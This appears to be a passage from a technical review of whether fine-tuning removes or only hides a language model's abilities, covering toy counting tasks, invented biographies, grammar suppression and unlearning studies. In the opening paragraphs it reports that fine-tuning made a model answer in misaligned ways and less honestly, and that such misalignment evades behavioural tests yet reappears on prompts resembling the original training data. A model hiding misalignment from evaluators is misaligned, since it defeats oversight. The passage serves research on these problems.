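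*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then added a vector for honesty, extracted from the model before tuning, to the tuned model's activations. The honesty score rose to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method. They infer that the tuned model still represents honesty in the same direction as the original, and that seems right, since otherwise the old vector would have had little effect. But the vector did more than reverse the drop in honesty, since the score ended far above the original model's, and the rate of misaligned answers fell only to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

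These experiments show that a tiny change can alter a model's behaviour on nearly every subject, and that measuring only its size would have missed this effect. They are not good tests of skills and knowledge, because a model that had forgotten calculus, or most of its Portuguese, could still write coherent English and become honest under steering.

Behavioural tests can also miss misalignment that a model has kept from earlier training. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which general evaluations no longer detected misalignment after the researchers diluted the harmful data with ordinary examples or fine-tuned the model again on harmless ones. The misaligned behaviour still appeared when a prompt resembled the original training data.

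## Artificial tasks where the model's abilities are known

Nobody has a full list of what Llama or GPT-4o could do before fine-tuning. When a fine-tuned model fails a test, researchers often don't know how the base model computed the answer, and they can't check for losses they haven't thought of. Some researchers therefore build small models with abilities they have chosen, fine-tune them, and examine their internals to see what happened to those abilities.

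In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested the effects of fine-tuning on artificial tasks where they knew the model's abilities. They conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically just adds a wrapper, and much of the later argument about wrappers starts from their study. Their evidence is strong under some conditions and weak under others, so anyone applying the conclusion to a real model needs to know those conditions.

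### Learning to count a second letter

Jain and colleagues define a capability as something that a linear readout can recover at some layer, and they also define how useful an old capability is for a new task. Suppose fine-tuning can add a function $g$ on top of an old capability $f_C$ so that $g \circ f_C$ gets every example in the fine-tuning data right. The capability is *strongly relevant* if $g \circ f_C$ also works on every other input in the new task, and *weakly relevant* if it fails on some of them.

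For example, a model that has to continue a film review in the same spirit could judge the reviewer's opinion, which is a strongly relevant ability. It could also look for words such as "not" and "bad". That often works, because negative words tend to come with negative opinions, but it fails on a review that calls a film "definitely not bad" and goes on to praise it.

The main experiment recreates this situation with letters. The researchers take a model that can count the a's in a string and fine-tune it to count the b's, on strings that each have exactly one more b than a. The model can get a perfect training score either by learning to count b's or by taking a shortcut, which is to count a's and add one. On a string with 12 a's and 20 b's, counting b's gives 20 and the shortcut gives 13. Counting a's is therefore only weakly relevant to the new task, and the wrapper would be whatever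 part of the network adds the one.

They tried this on two kinds of transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They made one kind with Tracr, a software tool that converts a short program into weights without any training. The program here marks every a, selects the marked positions and outputs how many there are. The resulting network has three blocks (groups of layers), and the researchers know how it counts a's because they wrote the program.

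The other kind of model learned to count in pretraining. It has about 3 million parameters in six blocks. Its training strings were 250 letters long and came from a *probabilistic context-free grammar*, a set of rules that expands a starting symbol step by step into a string, choosing at random where several rules apply. Markers in front of each string specified one of five tasks that involved counting or locating letters, such as counting the a's among the last 40 letters. The researchers also controlled how often the tasks asked about each letter, choosing b in 0.1%, 10% or 30% of cases and a in most of the rest.

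They then fine-tuned these grammar models only on counting b's, for 10,000 steps of 96 strings each. The planted coincidence, one more b than a, held in none, half, 80% or all of the fine-tuning strings. The learning rate was a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining average. In some other runs it equaled that average, which is higher than they normally count as fine-tuning.

Before tuning, every model counted a's almost perfectly. The model that had 0.1% of its practice on b's counted b's correctly 27.1% of the time, and the other two did so 99.9% of the time. The table shows the models' accuracy on new strings without the planted coincidence, after tuning at a tenth of the pretraining learning rate.

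| Practice with b in pretraining | Tuning strings with the coincidence | a's counted correctly (%) | b's counted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 10.2 | 99.8 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 6.6 | 85.7 |
| 0.1% | all | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| 10% | none | 85.3 | 99.9 |
| 10% | 80% | 34.6 | 99.4 |
| 10% | all | 13.5 | 3.6 |
| 30% | none | 97.5 | 100 |
| 30% | 80% | 87.4 | 100 |
| 30% | all | 41.2 | 19.6 |

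When the coincidence held in every tuning string, the model with little practice learned only the shortcut. It was right on all the new strings that had one more b than a's and on none of the others. Even the model that could already count b's dropped from 99.9% to 19.6% accuracy on strings without the coincidence after it was fine-tuned to count b's. Including one tuning string in five without the coincidence was enough to prevent this drop in that model.

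Models with more practice on b's also kept more of their old ability to count a's. With no coincidence in the data, the model with 30% practice still counted a's correctly 97.5% of the time, although no fine-tuning string had required it to. The accuracy of the model with 0.1% practice fell from 100% to 10.2%. On scores alone, this drop looks like the catastrophic forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen saw with addition facts.

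### Four tests for the old ability

Jain and colleagues looked for the lost ability to count a's in four ways, because each method has known weaknesses when used alone.

They started by pruning the tuned network in search of a wrapper. To find it, they measured the loss $L$ (the training error) on counting a's, and computed for each weight $w_i$ how much $L$ would change if that weight were zero. To a first approximation this is

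$$L(w_i = 0) - L \approx -\,w_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i},$$

so the weights with the largest product $w_i\,\partial L/\partial w_i$ are the ones whose removal should help most. In the grammar models they added up these products for whole neurons. After they deleted just 5 to 15 neurons from models tuned at the small learning rate with little practice on b's, the models counted a's well again, and their accuracy on b's dropped correspondingly. In a Tracr model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a's by more than 60%. They also checked that this model still gave a range of answers after the deletion, since a model stuck on one common number would sometimes be right by luck.

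This is the most persuasive of the four tests. The researchers used correct answers about a's to choose which neurons to delete, but deleting a few is very unlikely to give a network the ability to count if it couldn't already.

They also trained a linear probe on the output of each block to predict the number of a's. In most of the tuned models, the probe was about as accurate at each block as in the pretrained model. Its accuracy dropped when the models had little practice on b's and were tuned at the higher of the two usual learning rates. This evidence is weaker than that from the deletions. Counting is just addition, so a probe trained for 4,000 steps might recover a rough count even from a network that had never learned to count. Comparing the tuned models with the pretrained one doesn't show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from this.

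A transformer's *attention* determines how much each position in a text draws on each of the others. In the original Tracr model, all the attention went to the a's, and it still did after fine-tuning at a small learning rate. At a larger rate, the model began to attend to b's as well, but only if the tuning strings lacked the coincidence. When every string had the coincidence, the model still attended only to a's, as one would expect of a model that counts a's and adds one.

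At a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ and without the coincidence, the tuned Tracr model counted b's correctly only 27.2% of the time and a's 25.7%. It had lost much of its old behaviour without learning the new task, so the unchanged attention pattern is partly a sign that the fine-tuning hadn't worked.

The fourth test was reverse fine-tuning. They trained the tuned grammar models to count a's again, at a lower learning rate than in fine-tuning so that the weights couldn't move far. Models with plenty of practice on b's took 100 to 1,000 steps to count a's well, and models with little practice took about 3,000. For comparison, they gave the same training to a model that had learned to count only b's in pretraining. It needed 4,500 steps, and reached perfect accuracy only at the larger of the two learning rates.

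Since the comparison model already knew how to count, the tuned models' advantage must come from something they had kept about a's. Models with plenty of practice needed 4.5 to 45 times fewer steps than the comparison model, but they had often kept most of their accuracy on a's. Models that appeared to have lost the ability altogether needed only a third fewer steps, though a smaller learning rate was also enough for them.

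Two further experiments in the paper's appendix come closer to what developers do when they try to remove an ability. In one, the researchers trained a model to answer with the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. The model relearned the right answer about as quickly as the ordinary tuned models did, and a probe could still read the number of a's from its activations.

The other experiment imitates a jailbreak. The researchers gave the counting task three markers. In pretraining, one marker, the shared one, appeared with all three letters, and the other two appeared only with a. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's under the shared marker. Afterwards the model failed to count a's under the shared marker but did so perfectly under either of the others, as long as it had practised counting b's often enough in pretraining. A single marker can't have taught the model to count,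 whereas a prompt with worked examples could have. The probe also recovered the number of a's from the middle layers when the model answered wrongly under the shared marker.

### Stories with a twist

Sequences of letters are very different from natural language, so Jain and colleagues repeated some of the tests on models that write short children's stories. They pretrained models with 91 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story comes with an instruction that lists some of its features, such as dialogue, a bad ending or a twist, and the models learned to write stories that follow these instructions.

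They then tried to train the twists out of the models in three ways. *Filtering* means fine-tuning on stories without twists. *Filtering with randomisation* also adds requests for a twist to the instructions for these stories, so the model learns to ignore such requests. *Filtering with mix and match* replaces "foreshadowing" with "twist" in the instructions, so the model learns to respond to requests for a twist with foreshadowing. Next, they did reverse fine-tuning, which trained the models on stories that all had twists. For comparison, they gave the same training to a model that had seen no stories with twists in pretraining.

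The table shows the share of stories with a twist, as judged by a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers trained to detect twists.

| Stories with a twist (%), by steps of reverse fine-tuning | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, higher learning rate | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Filtering with randomisation, higher rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Filtering with mix and match, higher rate | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
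| The same three methods at the lower rate (range) | 12–69 | 44–88 | 62–81 | 81–94 |
| No twists in pretraining | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

All six tuned models wrote more twists than the comparison model after both 30 and 300 steps, but the comparison model had caught up by 3,000. Four of the six are poor evidence of recovery, because they were still writing twists in 31% to 69% of their stories when reverse fine-tuning began. The other two started at 12%, the same as the model that had never read a twist. The judge was wrong about 8% of the time, so these two may have been writing almost no twists at the start. After 30 steps they reached 56% and 44%, compared with 31% for the comparison model.

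That gap may amount to very few stories. All but one of the percentages in the table are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the researchers judged only 16 stories each time. If so, the two models wrote nine and seven twists, and the comparison model wrote five. One row falls from 88% to 50% and then rises to 75%, which also looks like noise. The agreement among all six models supports the conclusion better than any one row does, and so does the loss on stories with twists, which fell quickly in the tuned models to a level the comparison model never reached.

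Probes gave similar results. Using the tuned models' activations, they classified stories as having a twist or not almost as well as with the pretrained model's activations, and much better than with those of the model that had never been trained on a story with a twist. But recognising a twist is easier than writing one, so a model might still recognise twists after losing the ability to write them.

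### Where the wrapper account fails

Jain and colleagues found the clearest wrappers when the model had little practice with the new task and the fine-tuning data contained a shortcut. The results differed when either condition was missing or the learning rate was high.

Deleting a single weight from a Tracr model restored the old ability only if the tuning strings had the planted coincidence. Without it, at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, the model learned to attend to b's and counted them correctly 98.8% of the time. This looks much more like a new ability than a wrapper on the old one, although the model still attended to a's too. In the grammar models tuned at the highest rate, deleting neurons likewise revealed a wrapper only when every tuning string had the coincidence. At the middle rate a smaller share was enough, and at the lowest rate deleting neurons revealed a wrapper even without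 the coincidence.

High learning rates also did lasting damage in some cases. A Tracr model fine-tuned at a rate of $10^{-1}$ counted b's perfectly but never got the number of a's right, and reverse fine-tuning at a rate that would normally be enough didn't restore the ability. The grammar models recovered better. Even after fine-tuning at the highest rate, they could relearn to count a's at a small learning rate, though the number of a's was harder to read with a probe. The difference may be partly due to how the models were made. Most of the weights in a Tracr model are zero, which makes it unstable in training. Jain and colleagues had to add a little random noise to the weights before they could fine-tune it, and such a network may break more easily than one that learned its task.

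In a second Tracr task, the compiled model finds the fifth largest letter in a string by sorting the letters and reading off the fifth. The researchers fine-tuned it to report a letter from a different place, so the ideal change would leave the sorting alone and alter only the reading. That happened at the lowest of four learning rates, where the model reached 91.1% on strings without a shortcut. At the two middle rates, fine-tuning destroyed the sorting step and the model scored 28.5% and 52.6%. At the highest rate, fine-tuning also destroyed the sorting step, but the model scored 99.3%, so it must have been doing the task another way. The loss of the sorting step would not show in that score.

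Jain and colleagues acknowledge that toy models like these can only supply hypotheses about large ones. The clearest result of the counting experiments is that training takes a shortcut through an existing ability when the data allows it. The experiments don't show how often real fine-tuning data allows such a shortcut. It seems plausible for refusals, since a model can still work out a dangerous answer and only needs to learn when to withhold it. A base model learning to read legal contracts in an unfamiliar language has less existing ability to reuse.

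In the artificial tasks, a marker specifies exactly which task to do, whereas a real prompt can call on many abilities at once without marking where "customer service" ends and "translation" begins. The models are also small, they had learned their old tasks almost completely, and fine-tuning stopped after 10,000 steps. Other researchers have since used grammars to study how forgetting develops during fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues (2024) tested Llama on an object-tracking task and found that fine-tuning had probably not altered the underlying ability.

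Later work has also broadened the wrapper account. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) lists the study, with that of Yue and colleagues, among those that have raised pessimism about whether fine-tuning can teach a model fundamentally new abilities. The counting results don't justify that much pessimism. A grammar model with a shorter pretraining run and little practice with b's counted them correctly 5.2% of the time before tuning and 99.8% after tuning at the middle rate on data without the coincidence. The model could already count a's, so counting b's may have been a small step, but the experiments can't show how large a step must be to count as a new ability.

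### Memorised facts that tuning can't reach

In all these cases, the model seemed to lose an ability during fine-tuning. In the opposite case, a model memorises something perfectly in pretraining, but fine-tuning can't make it usable. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated this in *Physics of Language Models* with 100,000 invented people.

In one experiment, researchers gave each invented person a name and six facts, consisting of date of birth, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. A program turned the facts into a six-sentence biography, always in that order, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. The researchers pretrained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on the biographies until it predicted their facts with more than 99% accuracy. Then they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people, such as which company Anya Briar Forger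 worked for, and asked it the same questions about the other half.

The tuned model could answer almost none of these questions. With the best settings it answered 9.7% correctly, and most of its correct answers were dates of birth, which it got right a third of the time. The model had understood the questions, since its answers for the first half were nearly perfect under full fine-tuning. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on every biography 1,350 times, did no better, and neither did any of the many LoRA settings tested.

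Allen-Zhu and Li argue that fine-tuning had not erased the biographies, because LoRA, which changes the model much less than full fine-tuning, improved the result only slightly. This isn't decisive, since LoRA can also cause forgetting. Their probes are better evidence, because they ran them on the pretrained model before it had seen any questions. They probed for each fact at several points in the biographies. For the employer, accuracy stayed at about 2%, little better than guessing, until the word just before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%.

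So the model had learned which employer follows a particular run of text, but hadn't connected the employer with the person. When reciting Anya's biography, it could reach her employer only by first giving her birthday, birth city, university and subject, and a question supplies only her name. The model did better on dates of birth than on the other facts because every biography gave the date of birth directly after the name.

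This result changed completely when Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained the model on several biographies of each person, with the same facts but different wording, sentence order, or both. The table compares accuracy on questions after fine-tuning with how accurately a probe could read the start of the birth city's name from the pretrained model before the biography had mentioned any fact. Guessing would score 2.5% on the probe.

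| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Questions answered after tuning (%) | Birth city readable in advance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7 | 5.9 |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4 | 19.2 |
| Five wordings, in the fixed order | 41 | 44.6 |
| One wording, shuffled five times | 70 | 58.0 |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6 | 100 |

The 19.2% in the second row is probably an artifact of the shuffling. After shuffling, one biography in six opens with the birth city, and the phrase that introduces it is enough for the model to continue from memory. That alone would give about 19%. In the other rows, the tuned model answered questions about a fact more accurately when the pretrained model had linked that fact more strongly to the person's name. Results from a second probe, which was given only the name, also tracked question accuracy closely.

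The timing of the questions also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though it had read only one biography of each person, in the fixed order. The model therefore had enough capacity to learn the facts. But 80% of the training text in this run was questions, far more than any developer would use. The model also learned the answers about the first half from the questions before connecting them with the biographies, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to a student who studies to pass the test.

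These results are compatible with the wrapper account. Jain and colleagues define a capability relative to a range of inputs, and the pretrained model could continue biographies but not look up an employer by name, so fine-tuning had no lookup ability to wrap. The results do limit the superficial alignment hypothesis. A model may be able to recite a fact from pretraining word for word even though no later tuning can get it to use that fact to answer a question. So when a tuned model can't answer a question about something its base model could recite, fine-tuning isn't necessarily the cause.

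How often this happens in real models depends on their pretraining text. Web text usually describes well-known people and events many times in different words, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that this can help with obscure ones too. They added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, to a pretraining set in which the original people still had one shuffled biography each. They then fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Evidently, training on the celebrities' biographies led the model to store facts with the name for the original people too. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect, and the benefit was smaller when the two groups' biographies had different formats.

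Some evidence supports extending this to larger models. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses an adapted version of the same biographies, cites earlier work showing that small models trained on them store and use knowledge much as large language models do. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results with a billion parameters and biographies of 20 million people.

The boiler company could run into this problem if it continued pretraining its model on one copy of each technical manual before fine-tuning it on customers' questions. The model might reproduce the page on pressure valves but fail to identify which valve fits a given boiler. Earlier pretraining on texts about other companies' boilers might prevent that, if those texts were varied enough and similar enough to the company's manuals. Otherwise, Allen-Zhu and Li would advise rewriting the manuals in several ways before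 pretraining on them, because they found that fine-tuning is often too late to fix the problem.

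## How long kept abilities last as fine-tuning continues

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models for 10,000 steps and found that, with a small learning rate, the models still contained most of what they had learned in pretraining. An ability that lasts that long may still disappear later. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned small transformers for up to 10 million steps, ten times as long as the pretraining in their main experiment, and tested them throughout. They found that fine-tuning suppresses a behaviour quickly and wears away the representations behind it much later, and that the two changes have different causes.

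### A grammar with synonyms

The models learned an artificial language from the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of random grammars that Cagnetta and colleagues introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023). Every sequence starts as one symbol at the top of a tree. The grammar replaces it with a pair of symbols from the level below. It then replaces each of those with a pair from the next level, and so on down to the bottom level, whose symbols are the tokens the model reads. Each symbol has several possible pairs, called *synonyms*, and the grammar picks one at random.

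Suppose a small tree has two levels of rules. The top symbol P can become ab, ca, fd or ee. The middle symbol a can become 12, 31, 56 or 44, and b can become 21, 35, 62 or 14. If P becomes ab, the result might be 3162 or 5614. No pair belongs to two parents, so 56 always stands for a. A model that predicts the rest of a sequence well has to learn that 31 and 56 are interchangeable, because they carry the same information about what comes next.

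Before fine-tuning, Luo and colleagues delete some of the pairs for every symbol. Suppose P keeps ab and ca, a keeps 12 and 31, and b keeps 21 and 35. The fine-tuning data can then include 3121 but not 5614. Only 8 of the 64 ways to expand P remain. The data contains no new rules, and training adds no explicit penalty for using the deleted ones.

The main experiment used four levels of rules and 24 symbols. Each symbol had six pairs, three of which remained after the deletion. The full grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences of 16 tokens, and the restricted one about 344 million. Luo and colleagues pretrained a model with 12.6 million parameters on the full grammar for a million steps, then continued training it on the restricted grammar.

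At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), the researchers had the model generate 8,192 sequences, worked out the tree behind each one, and counted how often the model had used a deleted pair. A model that still follows the full grammar uses a deleted pair half the time.

They also measured whether the model still represents a deleted pair like its kept synonyms. They took a sequence $x$ from the restricted grammar and made a copy $Rx$ in which one hidden symbol expands into a deleted pair. In the small example, 3121 would become 5621. They then compared the model's activations $\hat h$ on the two sequences, rescaled to a common range, at the second-to-last token:

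$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat h(x)\cdot \hat h(Rx)\right],$$

where $d$ is the number of activations. The value is close to 1 if the swap makes no difference to the model. For comparison, they also replaced the hidden symbol with a different symbol, which shows how low $q$ falls when the meaning really changes. A linear probe served as a check. They trained it to name the hidden symbol using only kept pairs and tested it on deleted ones.

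The last test checked whether the model could still use deleted pairs when it read them. The model read a context full of deleted pairs, then had to predict a final token that follows the kept rules. Someone who no longer calls a radio "the wireless" can usually still understand a person who does, and the test looked for the same difference between using an expression and understanding it.

### Quick suppression, slow loss

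The share of deleted pairs in the model's own sequences fell from one half to near zero early in fine-tuning and stayed low. The model produced some ungrammatical sequences at first, but these soon became rare. Meanwhile, $q$ stayed close to 1, and the model's predictions after deleted pairs stayed close to the best possible. Both measures got worse only after orders of magnitude more steps, at about the same time.

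Between the two changes, a test of the model's output would suggest that the model had lost half the grammar when it still retained all of it. Late in the run, the output looked much the same, but the model had lost the deleted rules.

The deleted pairs at the bottom of the tree disappeared from the output first and those at the top last. The time this took was roughly proportional to

$$m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2},$$

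where $m_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of pairs each symbol keeps and $\ell$ is the level, counted from the bottom. With three pairs kept, suppression at the top level takes about five times as long as at the bottom.

Luo and colleagues explain this order by how much the next-token probabilities have to change. For two neighbouring tokens with the same parent, the restriction roughly doubles the probability of each remaining successor, from 1/6 to 1/3, and cuts the probability of each deleted successor from 1/6 to zero. This change is easy to detect in the data. Tokens that connect only through the top of the tree can be linked by many paths. The differences largely average out over these paths, so the gradient is weaker.

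The theory behind this formula assumes that the model's features stay fixed while their weights in the output change, and that later gradient steps keep the direction of the first. Those assumptions are reasonable only at the lowest level. When Luo and colleagues trained a simplified model that satisfies the first assumption, it suppressed the lowest-level rules when the formula predicts, but it was slower than the real model at the higher levels. They don't know why the formula still fits the real model there.

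Suppression spreads up the tree in order, but during the slow loss, the representations of all the tested levels began to fade at about the same time. The model had learned these hidden levels one after another in pretraining.

### Steady and random changes to the weights

Luo and colleagues trained with Adam, a common optimizer that makes each weight's update roughly the size of the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient. If every update pushes a weight in the same direction, the weight moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the direction is random each time, most of the pushes cancel and the weight typically moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Over 100 steps, that is about $10\eta$ instead of $100\eta$.

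The weights move steadily toward suppressing the deleted pairs because every batch lacks them. They also move randomly because each batch is a small sample of sequences, and differences between batches push the weights slightly off course. Later batches correct any damage this does to the model's handling of kept pairs, but damage to its representations of deleted pairs accumulates because no batch contains those pairs.

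If suppression requires a movement of size $D_1$ and losing the representations requires one of size $D_2$, the two times are

$$t_{\text{suppress}} \propto \frac{D_1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{lose}} \propto \left(\frac{D_2}{\eta}\right)^2.$$

With a learning rate one tenth as large, suppression takes 10 times as many steps and the loss of the representations takes 100 times as many. Times of 1,000 steps and 1 million steps, for example, become 10,000 and 100 million. Lowering the learning rate also helps a developer who trains only until the model behaves as intended. Training then takes 10 times as many steps, but the random drift by the end is $\tfrac{1}{10}\sqrt{10}$, or about a third, of its size at the higher rate.

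The main experiment tested this with three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. The curves for the share of deleted pairs coincided across the three rates when plotted against $\eta t$, as expected from steady movement. The curves for $q$ and for the linear probe coincided when plotted against $\eta^2 t$, as expected from random movement. The distance of the weights from their pretrained values grew roughly as $\sqrt{t}$ late in training.

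The slow loss could still have come from training that kept pushing down tokens the model had already suppressed. To test this, the researchers changed the training objective to ignore any wrong token that was already about 3,000 times less likely than the model's top choice. The share of deleted pairs then levelled off at a small value, but $q$ fell along the same curve as before, which is good evidence that continued suppression wasn't eroding the representations.

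Abro and Tahir's repair, which discards the many weak patterns in a weight change, rests on a similar idea about noise from small batches. Luo and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage during training, by moving each weight a small fraction of the way back towards its pretrained value $\theta_0$ at every step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\lambda(\theta_0 - \theta).$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. A strong enough pull kept the probe's accuracy close to 100% for the whole run, while a weak one only delayed its decline. Neither strength interfered with the suppression, which requires only a small movement from $\theta_0$.

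*Weight decay*, a common training setting, has the opposite effect because it pulls the weights towards zero, and so away from their pretrained values, over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. With a learning rate $\eta$ of $10^{-4}$ and a decay coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. When this time was shorter than the time noise took to destroy the representations, the model lost them sooner than it would have without weight decay.

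The times in this experiment are hard to apply to ordinary fine-tuning because Luo and colleagues used the same learning rate for fine-tuning as for pretraining, whereas developers usually use a much smaller one. If the scaling holds that far, the same model fine-tuned at a hundredth of the rate would take 10,000 times as long to lose its representations, far longer than any practical run.

### Relearning and prompting along the way

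Relearning speed was an imperfect sign of what the model had kept. Luo and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout fine-tuning, trained them again on the full grammar, and counted the steps until deleted pairs made up 45% of the pairs in the output. Later checkpoints took longer, and the slowdown began while the probe could still read the hidden symbols almost perfectly. Fine-tuning had kept lowering the probability of the deleted pairs after they had almost disappeared from the output, and relearning had to reverse that first.

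Before the representations decayed, the model relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them, but it took longer at the bottom level, since a new network learns those rules in very few steps and has no suppression to undo. By the end of fine-tuning, the model relearned only the top level faster than a new network. These relearning times come from a single run, but they are a reason not to treat slow recovery in reverse fine-tuning as proof that a model has lost an ability.

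Prompts didn't bring the deleted rules back either. When the researchers gave the model the first half of a sequence, with deleted pairs in it, the model wrote the rest almost entirely in kept pairs. But it could still interpret the deleted pairs. The rule at the top of the tree joins the two halves, so the model could choose a fitting second half only by identifying the symbol behind the first, and it usually did so even when the first half contained deleted pairs. A test that looked only for deleted pairs in the model's output would have missed this. Much later in fine-tuning, the model often wrote a second half that didn't fit, and this happened almost only when the prompt contained deleted pairs.

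### Losing French

Luo and colleagues then tried the same comparison with real language. They pretrained a 34-million-parameter model on about 3.3 billion tokens of web documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, machine-translated where the original was in the other language. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. Generating French corresponds to the deleted rules, and reading French to interpreting them.

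Well before the 100th step, the model stopped writing French. To see whether it still followed French, researchers compared its activations for a French sentence with those for the same sentence with the middle words shuffled. A model that encodes meaning should represent the two differently, and this one did until about step 100, after which the representations grew more alike. The model also became worse at using French context. Early in fine-tuning, relevant French sentences helped its predictions about as much as relevant English ones did, but by the end they helped hardly more than they would have helped a model that had never seen French.

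The training needed to relearn French rose sharply at about the same point. Models fine-tuned for up to 100 steps recovered their French almost immediately when trained on bilingual text again. Those fine-tuned for 1,000 steps or more needed almost as much training as a model trained only on English, though less than a new network. They had really lost French ability by comparison with the English-only model.

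The loss also came early. The first 100 steps contained about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the pretraining text. Behaviour still changed before the representations did, but the gap was far narrower than in the grammar experiment. Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate only in the grammar experiment, so they haven't shown that random drift destroyed the French. A steady gradient could have destroyed it if English-only training benefited from reusing the parts of the network that had handled French.

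Results were similar when fine-tuning used only French, when it omitted weight decay, and when Turkish replaced French. Turkish syntax is very different from English syntax, so the delay doesn't seem to depend on the two languages having much grammar in common.

### Larger models

The evidence for the same delay in larger models is weaker. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on Python files from which they had removed certain formatting habits. For example, they rewrote tabs and unusual indents as four spaces, and converted older ways of inserting values into text to the newest one. They report a similar separation only in some cases. A model may also need little of its knowledge to recognise tab indentation, so this is a less demanding test than French.

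Size may itself make a model harder to damage by random drift. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on general knowledge, maths, code and safety. The scores didn't change until the noise reached a certain level, and then they collapsed. The region where scores didn't change, called a *basin*, grew with model size. In the Llama and Qwen models, the basin for coding was narrower than the one for basic language ability, so coding would be among the first skills to fail.

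If fine-tuning moved the weights at random, abilities would last four times as long in a basin twice as wide, because the distance covered by random drift grows with the square root of time. But real fine-tuning doesn't move in purely random directions. When the researchers moved Qwen2.5-7B in the direction that ordinary instruction data had taken it, the basin was narrower than in random directions. They also found directions in which even a tiny movement destroyed every ability. Their tests measured only scores, so a model well inside its basin could already have lost some of what it represents.

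Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found both recoverable and lasting losses in Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model. They used gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict particular texts worse, to carry out 100 successive requests to forget scientific abstracts and code. They then briefly fine-tuned the model on the forgotten texts. The table shows accuracy on those texts and on others the model was meant to keep.

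| Learning rate | Texts to forget: after unlearning (%) | Texts to forget: after relearning (%) | Texts to keep: after unlearning (%) | Texts to keep: after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

The original model scored 78.9% on the texts to forget and 65.5% on the others. At the two lower rates, relearning fully restored both scores. The recovery on the forgotten texts proves little, because the relearning data contained them, but it didn't contain the other texts. At the highest rate, the same relearning did not undo the damage. After only six requests at that rate, though, relearning brought accuracy on the forgotten texts back to 70.5%, so the amount of training mattered as well as the rate.

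All three models had collapsed before relearning, and their scores at that stage gave little indication of which would recover. The distance their activations had moved from the original model's did indicate this. On the texts to forget, that distance averaged about 10 and 12 at the two lower rates and 133 at the highest. These results agree with Luo's in that output can fail long before representations do, but they don't support random noise as the explanation, since gradient ascent steadily pushes a model towards worse predictions and could cause all the damage by itself.

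### Training on new material

In their main experiments, Luo and colleagues always fine-tuned on a narrower part of the pretraining data, but most developers also want to teach the model something new. They tested this case briefly by replacing all the rules at one level of the grammar with newly drawn ones. The model quickly fell back to predictions based on the levels below the change, then slowly relearned the levels from there up. They measured only how the model did on the new grammar, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the old rules survived inside the model.

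Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested how well a model keeps old knowledge as fine-tuning continues, using invented biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used. They pretrained a model on 100,000 people, fine-tuned it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 of 62,500 steps.

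To see how much knowledge was left, they took checkpoints from throughout the run, trained each on half of the old questions for a single pass, and tested it on the other half. A model can't work out one invented person's birthday from another's, so this retraining couldn't have supplied the answers. Accuracy on the unseen half was still nearly 100% for the checkpoint at step 150, and 96% for the last one. They call the drop before retraining *spurious forgetting*, and explain it as the model losing the habit of applying its knowledge to a task rather than the knowledge itself.

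After 62,500 steps, the slow loss in this model came to only about 4 points, whereas the bilingual model lost most of its French within 1,000 steps. One likely reason is the learning rate, since Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned at 1/200 of their pretraining rate. The new task may also have helped, because answering questions about new people involves looking up facts in much the same way as answering questions about the old ones, whereas training on English does nothing to maintain French.

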